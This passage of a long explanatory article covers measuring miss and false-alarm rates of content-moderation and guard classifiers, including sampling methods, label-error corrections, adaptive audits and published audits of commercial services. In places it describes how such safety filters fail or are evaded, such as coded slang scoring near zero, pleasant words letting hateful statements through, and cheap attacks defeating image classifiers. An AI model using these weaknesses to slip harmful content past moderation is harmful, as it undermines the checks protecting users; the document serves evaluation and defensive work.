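This formula fails when errors are rare. With no misses it gives an interval of zero width, as if the classifier were certainly perfect. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations that nominal 95% intervals of this kind contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 test items. They recommend the Wilson interval, among others. With *z* = 1.96, it is:

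[*m̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*m̂*(1 − *m̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

When a test finds no misses, a simpler calculation gives an upper limit on the miss rate. A classifier with miss rate *m* catches all *n* harmful messages with probability (1 − *m*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *m* gives approximately 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. If a classifier misses none of 300 harmful messages, the deployer can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below about 1%.

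| Harmful test messages | Upper limit if the classifier misses none | 95% interval if it misses 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 3.5% to 25.6% |
| 100 | 3% | 5.5% to 17.4% |
| 300 | 1% | 7.1% to 13.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 8.3% to 12.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.0% to 11.1% |

The upper limit applies only to the kinds of messages tested. A test of 300 English requests for help with fraud doesn't measure the classifier's errors on threats in Tagalog. Drug safety researchers use the same rule to calculate a limit for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also works for subgroups of patients. Each subgroup has a smaller *n*, so its limit is higher. If the 300 messages consist of six kinds with 50 of each, the upper limit for any one kind is 6%.

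Rewordings don't count as independent messages either. Suppose a tester asks a language model for ten versions of each of 30 harmful requests. If the classifier always treats the versions of a request alike, the test contains only 30 independent cases, and the upper limit on the error rate after a test with no errors is 10%, not 1%. In real test sets, versions of a request are usually treated only partly alike, so the limit would fall between those two figures. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual correction for related items was also unreliable in small samples.

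### Sampling by score band

Most misses probably have scores just below the threshold, where a few thousand labels go further. The deployer can divide unflagged messages into score bands, label a random sample from each and scale each result up to the size of its band:

estimated misses = Σ *N*ᵦ × *k*ᵦ / *n*ᵦ

Here *N*ᵦ is the number of unflagged messages in band *b*, *n*ᵦ is the number labelled and *k*ᵦ is how many of those are harmful. The scaling, called reweighting, prevents the heavily sampled bands from distorting the total. The table shows a typical result if the deployer labels 1,000 messages in each of three bands.

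| Score band | Unflagged messages | Actually harmful | Found in 1,000 labels | Estimated misses | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 9,120 | 60 | 7 | 64 | about 120 |
| Middle | 70,000 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 210 |
| Lowest | 900,000 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2,700 |

A purely random sample of 3,000 unflagged messages would most likely have contained no misses. The stratified sample contains seven, and its estimate of 64 is reasonably close to the true 100. But almost all the uncertainty comes from the lowest band, where the sample can't rule out 2,700 misses.

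A blind spot does the most damage in the lowest score band. Imagine that users also send 200 harmful messages a day in a slang that the classifier doesn't recognise, all with scores near zero. This brings the total to 300 misses and the true miss rate to 25%. About four times in five, the 1,000 labels from the lowest band will include no harmful message, and the estimate will stay near 64. If they include one, it counts as 900 misses, and the estimate jumps to about 960. The estimate is still right on average over many repetitions, but the deployer usually runs the test once. If the deployer skips the lowest band to save money, the estimate will be too low even on average.

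Studies of the technique report that it greatly reduces the labelling needed when the scores are informative. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), from the Reserve Bank of Australia, simulated a rare category and took 60 labels from each of ten bands. The spread of the estimated recall (the share of relevant items a classifier finds) fell from 0.034 to 0.014. In simulations by Wei and colleagues, the best designs needed up to half as many labels as random sampling. They involved putting equal numbers of comments in each band, labelling a small pilot sample and then using the remaining labels where the pilot results varied most.

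Dobi and colleagues describe a more continuous use of the scores at Pinterest. Pinterest draws each item with a probability that rises with its number of views and its risk score, then divides by that probability when it adds up the results. Compared with sampling by views alone, this put 6 to 11 times as many harmful items in the sample. Pinterest also adds a small constant to every score so that low-scoring items can still be drawn. Relying too heavily on the scores can make the estimate less precise. When the researchers raised the scores to the fourth power in a simulation, the confidence interval became 2.9 times as wide as with the unmodified scores, because a few rarely drawn items carried very large weights.

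Misleading scores can make the sample worse than a random one. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, tested sampling designs on six datasets. With 50 labels on a breast cancer dataset, score-weighted sampling was 0.92 times as efficient as random sampling. Also dividing the cases into strata by a tumour measurement raised this to 1.65 times. On a dataset of handwritten digits, where the scores were a good guide to errors, the combined design was about nine times as efficient as random sampling with 100 labels.

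For a deployer, the equivalent of the tumour measurement is information from outside the vendor's classifier, such as a message's language, the product it came from or another model's score. Wei and colleagues made their bands with a separately trained language model, not the keyword filter they were testing. With bands made this way, a message that scores near zero on the vendor's classifier can still land in a heavily sampled band. The method also works for services that return only a flag.

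### Planted examples and second detectors

A deployer can write or collect harmful messages and send them to the classifier, rather than search for rare ones among unflagged messages. If the classifier misses 10% of harmful messages, about one in ten of these test messages will reveal a miss, compared with one in 9,800 random unflagged messages.

The measured miss rate depends on the mix of examples the tester chose. Suppose the classifier misses 4% of openly harmful requests and 40% of coded ones, and a sixth of the harmful traffic is coded. The true miss rate is 10%, but a test set with only open requests would show 4%, and one with equal numbers of both would show 22%. Planted examples therefore give good estimates for each kind of harmful request, but the deployer needs to know how common each kind is in its traffic to calculate the overall rate. Planted examples also can't reveal kinds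 of harm that the tester didn't think to include.

Acceptable messages belong in the test set too, because a filter that blocks everything would miss no harmful ones. In a September 2026 guide to testing guardrails, the software company Red Hat used public datasets with roughly equal numbers of risky and safe prompts. A small open classifier for jailbreaks and similar attacks caught 82.3% of the risky prompts and let through 97.7% of the safe ones, and 97.9% of its blocks were correct. If only 0.1% of prompts were risky and the classifier caught and let through the same shares, only about 3.5% of its blocks would be correct.

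A second detector can search real traffic for kinds of harm that the tester didn't anticipate. Suppose it catches 90 of the 100 misses in the example and has a 2% false-alarm rate. It will flag about 19,670 messages that the vendor's classifier didn't, and people who check those will find one miss per 219 messages, about 45 times the rate from random review. The deployer won't learn about the ten harmful messages that both classifiers missed, and that number may be much larger if the two have similar weaknesses. If the second detector finds only 20 of the 100 misses, the deployer will calculate a miss rate of 20 out of 920, or 2.2%, instead of 10%.

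*Catching One in Five* (2026) examined this problem in AI agents that handle transactions with customers. An automated judge found only about 20% of the known kinds of failure. The paper concludes that, without separate human labels, a report of no failures from such a judge puts no upper limit on the true failure rate.

| Method | Labels per miss found in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
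| Random unflagged messages | 9,800 | Cost |
| Messages just below the threshold | 152 | Misses with low scores |
| Planted examples | 10 | Kinds of harm that nobody planted |
| Messages flagged by a second detector | 219 | Misses that both classifiers share |

### Wrong labels

All these methods treat the reviewer's label as the truth. Consider a test of a classifier with a 2% false-alarm rate and a 10% miss rate, on 1,000 messages labelled acceptable. If 5% of the labels are wrong, the set contains 950 acceptable messages and 50 harmful ones. The classifier flags 19 of the acceptable messages and, correctly, 45 of the harmful ones. The tester counts all 64 as false alarms:

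measured false-alarm rate = 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 90% = 6.4%

The classifier's apparent false-alarm rate is more than three times its true rate, because 70% of the apparent false alarms are correct flags. Even a perfect classifier would appear to have a false-alarm rate of 5%.

Reviewers' labeling errors distort the estimates differently in random traffic. Suppose reviewers mislabel 5% of all messages in the million-message example. Hardly any of the messages they label acceptable are harmful, so the measured false-alarm rate stays at 2.0%. But they label 49,950 acceptable messages as harmful, and the classifier correctly leaves 48,951 of those unflagged. These count as misses and far outnumber the real ones, so the apparent miss rate is 96%.

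Dobi and colleagues found that errors of this kind dominate when harm is rare. If 0.1% of content is harmful and a reviewer wrongly labels 0.1% of the rest harmful, about half of the content labelled harmful will be harmless. A deployer can avoid most of these errors by having a second reviewer check every unflagged message that the first labels harmful. If the first reviewer wrongly labels 5% of harmless messages harmful, a sample of 3,000 will need about 150 extra checks. Reviewers shouldn't see the classifier's decisions, or they may repeat its mistakes and make it look more accurate than it is.

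The assumption of 5% may be too low for public test sets. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) had people relabel prompts from WildGuardMix, a common dataset for training and testing guard models, and their labels matched the originals for only 72.5% of prompts. They judged 15.2% of prompts harmful that the dataset called safe, and 12.3% safe that it called harmful. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of language models labelling another dataset, BeaverTails, disagreed on 10% to 20% of items. *GLiGuard* (2026), which introduces an open guard model, attributes a substantial share of that model's apparent errors to ambiguous or doubtful labels.

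A deployer can correct for label errors if it knows how common they are. The standard method, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, comes from medical screening:

true harmful share = (labelled harmful share − *a*) / (*c* − *a*)

Here *c* is the share of harmful messages that the labeller recognises, and *a* is the share of acceptable messages that it wrongly calls harmful. If *c* is 95%, *a* is 5% and the labeller calls 6% of all messages harmful, the true share is about 1.1%. This result is very sensitive to *a*, rising to 1.7% if *a* is really 4.5% and falling to 0.6% if it is 5.5%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the same correction for language models used as labellers, with both rates estimated from a human-labelled set. But *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when *c* and *a* are close together,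 which means the labeller is weak.

That paper also considers prediction-powered inference, which uses a few human labels to correct an estimate based on many automatic ones. Suppose a language model labels 6% of 10,000 messages as harmful. On 500 other messages, the model labels 7% as harmful but people label 5%. The model overcounts by 2 points on those messages, so the simplest version of the method subtracts 2 points from 6% and estimates that 4% are harmful. The correction works only if the 500 messages are a random sample of the same traffic.

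High agreement between the model and people isn't a reason to skip correcting the model's scores. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found in simulations that uncorrected scores led to false findings, and that for many measures of agreement the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". The paper's software requires at least 15 human labels to calculate anything.

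### When the vendor's policy isn't the deployer's

Some disagreements are about policy rather than labelling mistakes. The history tutor from the first section blocks lessons on genocide because Microsoft's default rules cover them, so better labels wouldn't change that. A deployer can handle this by labelling each test message twice, once under the vendor's published policy and once under its own.

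The error rates that matter for a deployer's users are those measured against the deployer's own policy, but the vendor's policy helps to explain the errors. If the classifier blocks 100 lessons that the deployer's policy allows, and 80 of them break the vendor's rules, applying those rules more accurately would fix at most 20 of the errors. To fix the other 80, the deployer has to change a category setting, add its own exceptions or use a model that accepts a custom policy. When the vendor describes a category in only a sentence or two, reviewers may be unable to tell whether a message breaks the vendor's rules, and they should mark such messages as undecidable.

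If a model accepts a custom policy, a deployer needs to test whether it follows that policy. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tested models on the same images under different rules. It found that the models often recognised risky content but didn't consistently change their verdicts when the rules changed. A deployer can run a small version of this test by sending the same messages under two policies that should give opposite verdicts. *SafePyramid* (2026) evaluates models on one rule at a time as well as on a whole policy, which helps a tester find the rule that causes the errors.

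Public benchmarks have the same problem, because each uses its own definition of harm. *Poly-Guard* (2025) notes that a category such as privacy violation can mean very different things in different domains. *Safety-Flag* (2026), which combines seven safety benchmarks, reports each separately instead of merging them into a universal policy. A deployer should do the same and give most weight to the benchmark whose rules are closest to its own.

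### Auditing with few queries

Sometimes a buyer has plenty of labels but can send few queries, because the vendor charges for each one or limits the number. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this case. It estimates how much better a classifier ranks messages about one social group than messages about another, measured as the difference between the two AUCs.

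The tester starts with a large set of messages with known labels and groups, and sends a small sample to the classifier. The tester then trains two small language models to imitate the classifier's scores. Both must stay close to those scores, but one is trained to make the gap between the groups as large as possible and the other to make it as small as possible. The true gap should lie between the two results. Next, the tester sends the classifier the messages on which the two models disagree most, since those scores will narrow the range most, and repeats the process until the range is small enough.

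The researchers first tested the method on about 50,000 news comments, using a hate-speech classifier they had deliberately biased. The method needed 144 queries on average to reduce the error to 0.02, while stratified random sampling needed 5,956. For an error of 0.05, the figures were 80 and 452. The researchers also had GPT-4.1-mini infer people's occupations from short biographies and measured the gap between men and women. There the method needed 340 queries to reach an error of 0.02, compared with 1,748.

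These counts show when the average error fell below the target, which the researchers could see because they knew the true gap. A real auditor doesn't know it and has to rely on the calculated range. On the comments, that range contained the true gap at least 95% of the time. For GPT-4.1-mini, it did so only 33% to 37% of the time, apparently because the small imitations were too unlike the model. When the true gap fell outside the range, it was usually by only about 0.01, so the range is still a useful rough guide, though not a 95% confidence interval.

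For most deployers, labels are scarcer than queries. OpenAI's moderation endpoint is free, for example, but human labelling costs money. Hartmann and colleagues assume that the labels already exist, so their method doesn't reduce that cost. It suits a deployer that already has thousands of labelled messages and wants to compare, say, dialects or groups of users each time the vendor releases a new model. It doesn't directly give a miss rate at a threshold, although the researchers suggest extending it to differences in error rates.

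### Audits that can stop at any time

People who test a classifier by hand rarely follow a fixed plan. They try a few messages, notice a weakness, try more of the same kind and stop when they are convinced. Standard significance tests aren't valid for this kind of testing. If a tester recalculates one after every message and stops at the first "significant" result, they will eventually appear to find a weakness even in a classifier that has none.

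Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, solve the problem by treating the audit as a series of bets. The tester sets a minimum performance and a minimum size for the groups that matter, such as a catch rate of 90% for every kind of message that makes up at least 5% of the harmful traffic. The tester then starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that the chosen kind has a lower catch rate, for instance 70%. After each harmful message, the stake changes by the ratio of the two probabilities:

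- a miss multiplies it by 0.30/0.10 = 3
- a catch multiplies it by 0.70/0.90 ≈ 0.78

If the true catch rate is exactly 90%, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 0.78 + 0.1 × 3 ≈ 1, so the tester can't expect to gain. If it is higher, the tester should expect to lose. In either case, the probability that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however the tester chooses messages and whenever they stop. A stake of 20 is therefore valid evidence, at the usual 5% level, that the classifier catches less than 90% of some kind of message. Three misses in a row at the start are enough, because they bring the stake to 27. If the true catch rate is 70%, the stake takes roughly 20 messages to reach 20.

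Passing an audit takes longer. The tester first commits to a fixed number of attempts at finding a weakness (the study mainly used 40). The researchers prove that no valid test can do better than chance at declaring a pass before those attempts are finished. After that, a second stake starts at 1 and grows when the classifier does well. If the tester bets on a catch rate of 95% against the required 90%, each catch multiplies this stake by 1.056 and each miss halves it. The classifier then needs at least 56 catches to pass, even if it misses nothing.

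The two experiments covered tasks other than safety classification. One used science questions with simulated accuracy, and the failing AI system was weak in chemistry. An auditor that already knew about this weakness could prove it with 15 to 25 questions. Auditors that had to discover it from the results needed more questions, but did much better than those that sampled evenly across subjects. The other experiment tested a system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from medical notes. Its accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories, and the adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak ones.

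A pass means only that this auditor's strategy didn't find a failing group. In the experiments, systems with real weaknesses often passed the audits that sampled evenly. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass shows general robustness only if the strategy would eventually find any weakness that exists and has a large enough budget. A deployer whose testers know only English therefore can't take a pass as proof that a multilingual product is generally robust. The stake also isn't an estimate of the miss rate, because the tester deliberately looks for the worst cases.

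### A test protocol

A deployer with traffic like that in the example could combine these methods. Before testing, it should write down its policy, its threshold, the kinds of harm it will test for and the results it would accept. If it needs data to choose the threshold, it should use messages outside the test set, because a threshold tuned on the test set will perform better there than in use.

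| What the deployer wants to know | Messages to label | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | Random flagged messages | 400 | 1.95% to 2.03% |
| Miss rate for each of five common kinds of harm | Known harmful messages of each kind | 385 per kind, 1,925 in all | About 10%, give or take 3 points |
| Whether the miss rate for one especially dangerous kind is below 1% | Known harmful messages of that kind | 299, with no misses | 95% confidence |
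| Weaknesses in narrower groups | Harmful messages chosen as the audit proceeds | Up to 250 | A failing group, a pass or no conclusion |
| Label error | Random test messages, labelled again by an expert | 457 | About 5%, give or take 2 points |
| Misses in real traffic | Random unflagged messages from three score bands | 1,000, 1,000 and 27,000 | An upper limit on total misses |

The 385 comes from 1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.03², and the 457 from the same formula with an error rate of 5% and a margin of 2 points. Each interval has 95% confidence by itself. To have 95% confidence that all five miss rates are within their margins, the deployer needs 664 messages per kind.

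The test for the dangerous kind can fail a classifier that meets the 1% standard. One that misses 0.5% of such messages has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 of them without a miss. The deployer can allow one miss if it uses 473 messages, or two if it uses 628, as long as it decides this in advance. Adding messages after a disappointing result would invalidate the 95% confidence.

The first five rows take 3,331 labels, or about 56 hours of work at a minute each. The last row takes 29,000 labels and 483 hours, which two or three people could complete in a month. The deployer would draw the messages from the whole month's traffic and express the results as a daily average. Most of the labels go to the lowest band. If none of the 27,000 messages labeled there is a miss, the upper limit for that band is about 100 misses a day (3/27,000 × 900,000). If the other two bands give the same results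 as before, the three upper limits add up to about 430 misses a day. Against 900 catches, that is a miss rate of at most 32%, for a classifier whose true rate is 10%. A deployer that can't do this last step can still report a miss rate for each kind of harm it tested, but it has no sound basis for a single overall figure.

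## What outside audits of commercial classifiers have found

A deployer that can't label thousands of its own messages may turn to tests that others have already run. Researchers have audited several commercial classifiers, mostly on hate speech, using the same black-box access that customers have.

### Five services and four datasets

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent over five million queries to five services between March and August 2024. The services were OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Perspective, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, Google's text moderation service and Amazon Comprehend. The researchers used four public datasets:

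- ToxiGen: 7,800 mostly machine-written statements, in which the hate is usually implicit and contains no slurs
- Civil Comments: 50,000 longer comments written by people
- HateXplain: 14,000 short posts, many of them openly hateful
- SBIC: 33,000 posts that often rely on stereotypes

Each service categorizes harmful text differently, so the researchers chose the categories that best matched each dataset and used the highest score among them. The table gives the false-alarm rate followed by the miss rate.

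| Service | ToxiGen | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.2% / 51.9% | 7.5% / 8.1% | 44.2% / 20% | 12.9% / 25.1% |
| Google | 39.1% / 35.5% | 58.4% / 1.8% | 76.8% / 4% | 50.3% / 22.4% |
| Microsoft | 16.4% / 63.9% | 20.4% / 28.1% | 61.2% / 10.3% | 32% / 42% |
| OpenAI | about 3% / 56% | 17.1% / 25.6% | 41.1% / 8.9% | 9% / 53.4% |
| Perspective | 1.2% / 75.4% | 3.3% / 20.9% | 42.3% / 20.6% | 21.8% / 55% |

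The ToxiGen figures for OpenAI in this table are corrected. The published rates of 5.6% and 33.2% imply that the endpoint labelled about 81% of a balanced dataset correctly, but the published accuracy is 70.3%. *Watching the Watchers* (Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer, 2024), an earlier audit of all these services except Perspective, reports a miss rate of 56.0% for OpenAI on ToxiGen. That rate fits the published accuracy if the false-alarm rate was about 3%.

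On ToxiGen, Perspective and Google's service labelled almost the same share of statements correctly, 61.6% and 62.7%, but Perspective missed more harmful statements and Google's service wrongly flagged more acceptable ones. If their error rates held for a deployer with a million messages a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, Perspective would catch 246 harmful messages and wrongly flag about 12,000 acceptable ones. Google's service would catch 645 and wrongly flag about 391,000.

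Perspective's high miss rate was partly due to the threshold, and a lower one would have caught more of the hateful statements. Its AUC on ToxiGen was 0.829, compared with 0.650 for Google's service, so its scores separated hateful from acceptable statements fairly well.

All five services missed more hate on ToxiGen and SBIC, where it is often implicit, than on the other two datasets. They raised the most false alarms on HateXplain, where they flagged 41% to 77% of acceptable posts.

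Performance also varied by the group a message was about. For each group, the researchers calculated an AUC on a test set in which half the messages were about that group and half came from the whole dataset. On Civil Comments, Amazon's AUC was 0.95 for women but 0.85 for LGBTQIA+ people. On ToxiGen, Microsoft's was 0.49 for LGBTQIA+ people, no better than guessing. Google's service flagged 385 of ToxiGen's 400 statements about Jewish people, although only 200 were hateful. Most services often missed hate against disabled people.

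### Sentences that differ only in the group named

Error rates can differ between groups even when a classifier treats them the same, because a dataset may contain harder messages or less reliable labels for one group. A paired-sentence test avoids both problems by changing only the name of the group and comparing the two scores.

Hartmann and colleagues paired 34 words for marginalised groups with words for dominant ones, such as "gay" with "straight" and "Muslim" with "Christian". They used these to make 25,738 text pairs from simple templates and 9,190 from HateXplain posts. "Being Muslim is fun" scored an average of 0.42 across the services, and "Being Christian is fun" scored 0.36. A threshold of 0.40 would block only the sentence about Muslims, while 0.50 would allow both. A difference in scores therefore affects users only when the deployer's threshold falls between the two scores.

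Words for LGBTQIA+ people raised the scores most, and did so on every service. The average increase was 0.24 for "gay" but only 0.05 for "LGBTQ+", so a test that used only the abbreviation would have missed most of the problem. Words for Latino people often scored lower than the equivalent words for white people. Amazon's service gave noticeably higher scores to acceptable sentences about Muslims and Jews, but not to hateful ones. Hateful sentences already score close to the maximum, so naming a different group can't raise their scores much. OpenAI's endpoint showed the least bias overall.

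This test appeals to deployers mainly because it needs no human labels. The tester only has to decide that both sentences deserve the same score. That is easy for "Being gay is great", but harder for real posts, where changing the group can turn a familiar stereotype into nonsense. The test also does not cover groups missing from the word list. Hartmann and colleagues could draw no firm conclusion about disability, because suitable words appeared in none of the templates and in only 31 HateXplain pairs.

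### Which words raise the score

The third experiment in *Lost in Moderation* used SHAP to estimate how much each word contributed to a wrong decision. SHAP hides different combinations of words and records how the score changes. A word's contribution is the average change in score when it is revealed, taken over every order in which the words could be revealed.

Suppose a classifier scores the phrase "gay wedding" 0.40. With both words hidden the score is 0.10, with only "gay" visible it is 0.50, and with only "wedding" visible it is 0.10. Revealing "gay" adds 0.40 if it comes first and 0.30 if it comes second, so its contribution is the average, 0.35. The contribution of "wedding", calculated the same way, is −0.05. The two contributions sum to 0.30, the full rise from 0.10 to 0.40.

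A 20-word message has more than a million combinations of hidden and visible words, so testers have to estimate each word's contribution from a sample. Even with sampling, this experiment took over a million queries, and the Perspective and Microsoft tests each ran continuously for two weeks.

Words such as "gay", "jews" and "muslim" were among the main causes of false alarms. Words with pleasant associations, such as "lucky", "health" and "brave", helped hateful statements go undetected. Two of the researchers also read 928 false alarms and 1,086 misses. Neutral mentions of a group made up 27% of Microsoft's false alarms and 15% of OpenAI's, but only 6% of Perspective's. Implicit hate accounted for 19% to 28% of each service's misses. Because the experiment covered only errors, it can't show how often the same words helped the services decide correctly.

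Google's service flagged nearly every statement about Jewish people and had a very high false-alarm rate for text about disability, but it showed no large bias against Muslims in the paired sentences. The word lists may also explain this difference. The words behind the service's false alarms included "hindu", "mormon", "weapon" and "tax". Some of its 16 categories, including "Religion & Belief", "Health" and "Finance", identify topics rather than abuse. If the researchers counted high scores in these categories as hate, neutral text about Judaism would be counted as a false alarm. Changing "Muslim" to "Christian" would make little difference to the score, since both words concern religion. This can't be the whole explanation if, as the researchers report, the false-alarm rate stayed high when they chose other categories.

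### HateCheck's functional tests

Datasets collected from the internet mix many kinds of messages, so a classifier's overall error rate on them doesn't show which kinds it gets wrong. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) uses functional testing, a method from software engineering. Each functional test is a set of short cases that check one ability, such as recognising a threat or distinguishing hate from a message that quotes hate to condemn it.

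The researchers chose the abilities by reviewing earlier studies and interviewing 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate. They wrote 18 tests of hateful text and 11 of acceptable text that resembles it. For example, "I love immigrants" is the counterpart of "I hate immigrants". Five trained people labelled each case. The researchers then removed unclear cases and others built from the same templates, which left 3,728. They tested Perspective in December 2020 and SiftNinja, a commercial service from Two Hat, in January 2021. The table shows the share of cases each service labelled correctly in six of the tests.

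| Type of text | Correct label | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct threats against a group | Hateful | 100% | 4.5% |
| Hate expressed with a slur | Hateful | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Neutral statements that name a group | Acceptable | 84.1% | 100% |
| Slurs that members of a group use about themselves | Acceptable | 28.4% | 18.5% |
| Negated hate, such as "No [group] deserves to die" | Acceptable | 3.8% | 96.2% |
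| Quotations of hate that condemn it | Acceptable | 15.6% | 79.8% |

Across the whole suite, Perspective correctly classified 89.5% of the hateful cases and 48.2% of the acceptable ones, while SiftNinja correctly classified 9.0% and 86.6%. SiftNinja labeled almost everything acceptable, so its high scores on negation and quotation don't show that it can recognize either. A tester therefore needs to read each result on acceptable text alongside the result on its hateful counterpart.

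A bad result is more informative than a good one. Failing nearly every case of negated hate reveals a weakness in the classifier, but if it passes them all, Röttger and colleagues conclude only that this particular weakness didn't appear. The cases are also short, in English and without surrounding conversation. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the method to ten languages with up to 27 tests each, but omits reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalent.

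### Newer products and 2026 audits

Some of the products audited in *Lost in Moderation* have since been replaced. Microsoft deprecated Azure Content Moderator in February 2024, a month before the audit began, and will retire it on 15 March 2027. According to Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions*, the replacement returns several severity levels instead of a yes-or-no label and works in several languages, whereas the old classifiers supported only English. OpenAI introduced its current moderation model in September 2024, a month after the last experiment, and Perspective is about to close. Google's service was running on PaLM 2, a language model from 2023, and Amazon did not disclose a model version.

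The 2024 error rates are therefore a poor guide to what a new customer of Microsoft or OpenAI would get. The audit is more useful as a list of weaknesses to check in newer products, because a weakness can last for years. In 2020, Perspective flagged most text that condemned hate, and such text still made up 9% of the false alarms that Hartmann and colleagues examined in 2024.

One such weakness is the treatment of reclaimed slurs. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested OpenAI's current endpoint and other systems on 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs and labelled by at least five members of the relevant community. OpenAI's endpoint gave raised hate or harassment scores to many posts that the annotators considered reclaimed, and hate scores near zero to many insulting uses of one slur. The study also describes written verdicts from the endpoint, but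 OpenAI documents it as returning scores and flags, so the score results are more reliable evidence.

The study used annotators' answers to a question that told them to suppose the author belonged to the community, while OpenAI's endpoint received only the text. Part of the disagreement may therefore come from missing context rather than from misinterpretation of the text. A deployer that runs a forum for one community has information about the people posting that a classifier given isolated posts lacks.

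Chance and Chang also tested open guard models. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post, although its developers built it mainly to judge requests to AI systems. Google's ShieldGemma accepts a written policy. When the researchers added that reclaimed slurs were allowed, its average score for reclaimed uses fell by 0.13, which reduced false alarms. Its average score for derogatory uses also fell, by 0.06, which made real abuse more likely to pass.

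*From Evaluation to Guardrails* (Pakzad, 2026) describes tests at Mozilla.ai of guardrails for AI systems that advise refugees and asylum seekers. The guardrails' scores differed between English and Farsi versions of the same policy. The guardrails also often approved claims they couldn't check, such as whether an aid organisation existed. In a session where 35 people tried guardrails with and without tools such as web search, 90% of the verdicts were the same either way. In one case a search exposed a factual error, and the verdict fell from a pass to borderline. These guardrails were language models following custom policies, so the results don't measure the fixed classifiers that most vendors sell, but they show that a deployer should test each language separately, even when the policy is the same.

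Deliberate evasion is a separate problem. Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) found in *Old Tricks, New Models* that methods needing few resources could defeat commercial image classifiers from OpenAI, Amazon and Google.

### Why public benchmarks mislead

A vendor's score on a public benchmark may be accurate but of little use to a buyer, because the same classifier can score much lower on other datasets. Jigsaw reported AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99 for Perspective on its own test data. Hartmann and colleagues measured 0.972 on Civil Comments, a dataset Jigsaw published, but only 0.829 on ToxiGen, 0.739 on SBIC and 0.702 on HateXplain. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) give a broader reason for such differences: existing datasets cover only some of the possible risks and define their categories inconsistently.

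Another possible cause is contamination, meaning that the test items, or close copies of them, were in the model's training data. The 2024 forerunner reports this suspicion about Amazon's service, which labelled about 92% of Jigsaw's comments correctly but only about 70% of ToxiGen's statements. Outsiders can't confirm it because Amazon's training data isn't public, and Jigsaw's comments may simply have been easier to classify.

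*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten open guard models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. The accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points, but its accuracy on the public prompts was 56.2%.

Some of these gaps partly reflect the mix of prompts. In the public set, 500 of the 1,300 prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A model that lets most prompts through will do better on the public set, even if it hasn't memorised anything. Meta's Llama Guard 3 (the 8-billion-parameter version) was right on 97.3% of all harmless prompts and 21.8% of all harmful ones. With those rates on both sets, it would score about 51% on the public prompts and 27% on the new ones. That 24-point gap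 is close to the 26 points Young reports. The mix also accounts for about 5 points of Granite Guardian's 6.5-point gap, but only about 3 of Qwen3Guard's 57.

Qwen3Guard's drop is therefore real, and far larger than the new set's margin of error of about 8 points. Contamination could explain it, but so could the difficulty of the new prompts, which were less openly harmful than many of the public ones and which Young wrote to test suspected weaknesses. To tell which, a tester could write new prompts that are as direct as the public ones and cover the same subjects. A large drop on those would point to contamination. If the model failed only on subtler prompts, difficulty would be the better explanation. Young's study has no such comparison and doesn't claim to prove contamination. Either explanation means the 91.0% overstates how well the model would handle unfamiliar requests in deployment.

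*GuardNet* (2026) reports that a detector called protectai-v2 had a perfect F1 score on a test set that overlapped with public data, but scored zero on 200 unseen examples. The paper treats this as evidence of memorisation. But if developers trained the detector to find text that tries to override an AI system's instructions, it might ignore ordinary harmful requests because they fall outside its task. That would explain a score of exactly zero at least as well as memorisation does.

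Searching the training data for test items helps only a little. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which compares 15 guard models, includes such a search but warns that low overlap on an English test doesn't prove independence, because the search covered only one language. The search could have missed a translated copy. Customers of a closed service can't run even this check. Young's study excluded commercial services because their terms restrict adversarial testing, so it offers no direct evidence about the products most deployers buy.

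### How far the results apply to a buyer

The mix of messages in an audit rarely resembles a deployer's traffic. Hartmann and colleagues describe their datasets as evenly split between hateful and acceptable text, although their results imply that about 59% of the HateXplain posts were hateful. Harmful messages are far rarer in ordinary traffic, so a much smaller share of a classifier's flags would be correct there.

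An audit's error rates may also not apply to a deployer's own traffic. Much of the acceptable text in hate-speech datasets mentions minority groups or uses rude language, which makes false alarms likely. Most messages to a bank's chatbot do neither, so its false-alarm rate would probably be much lower. The rate on a support forum for gay teenagers might be closer to the audit's, or even higher.

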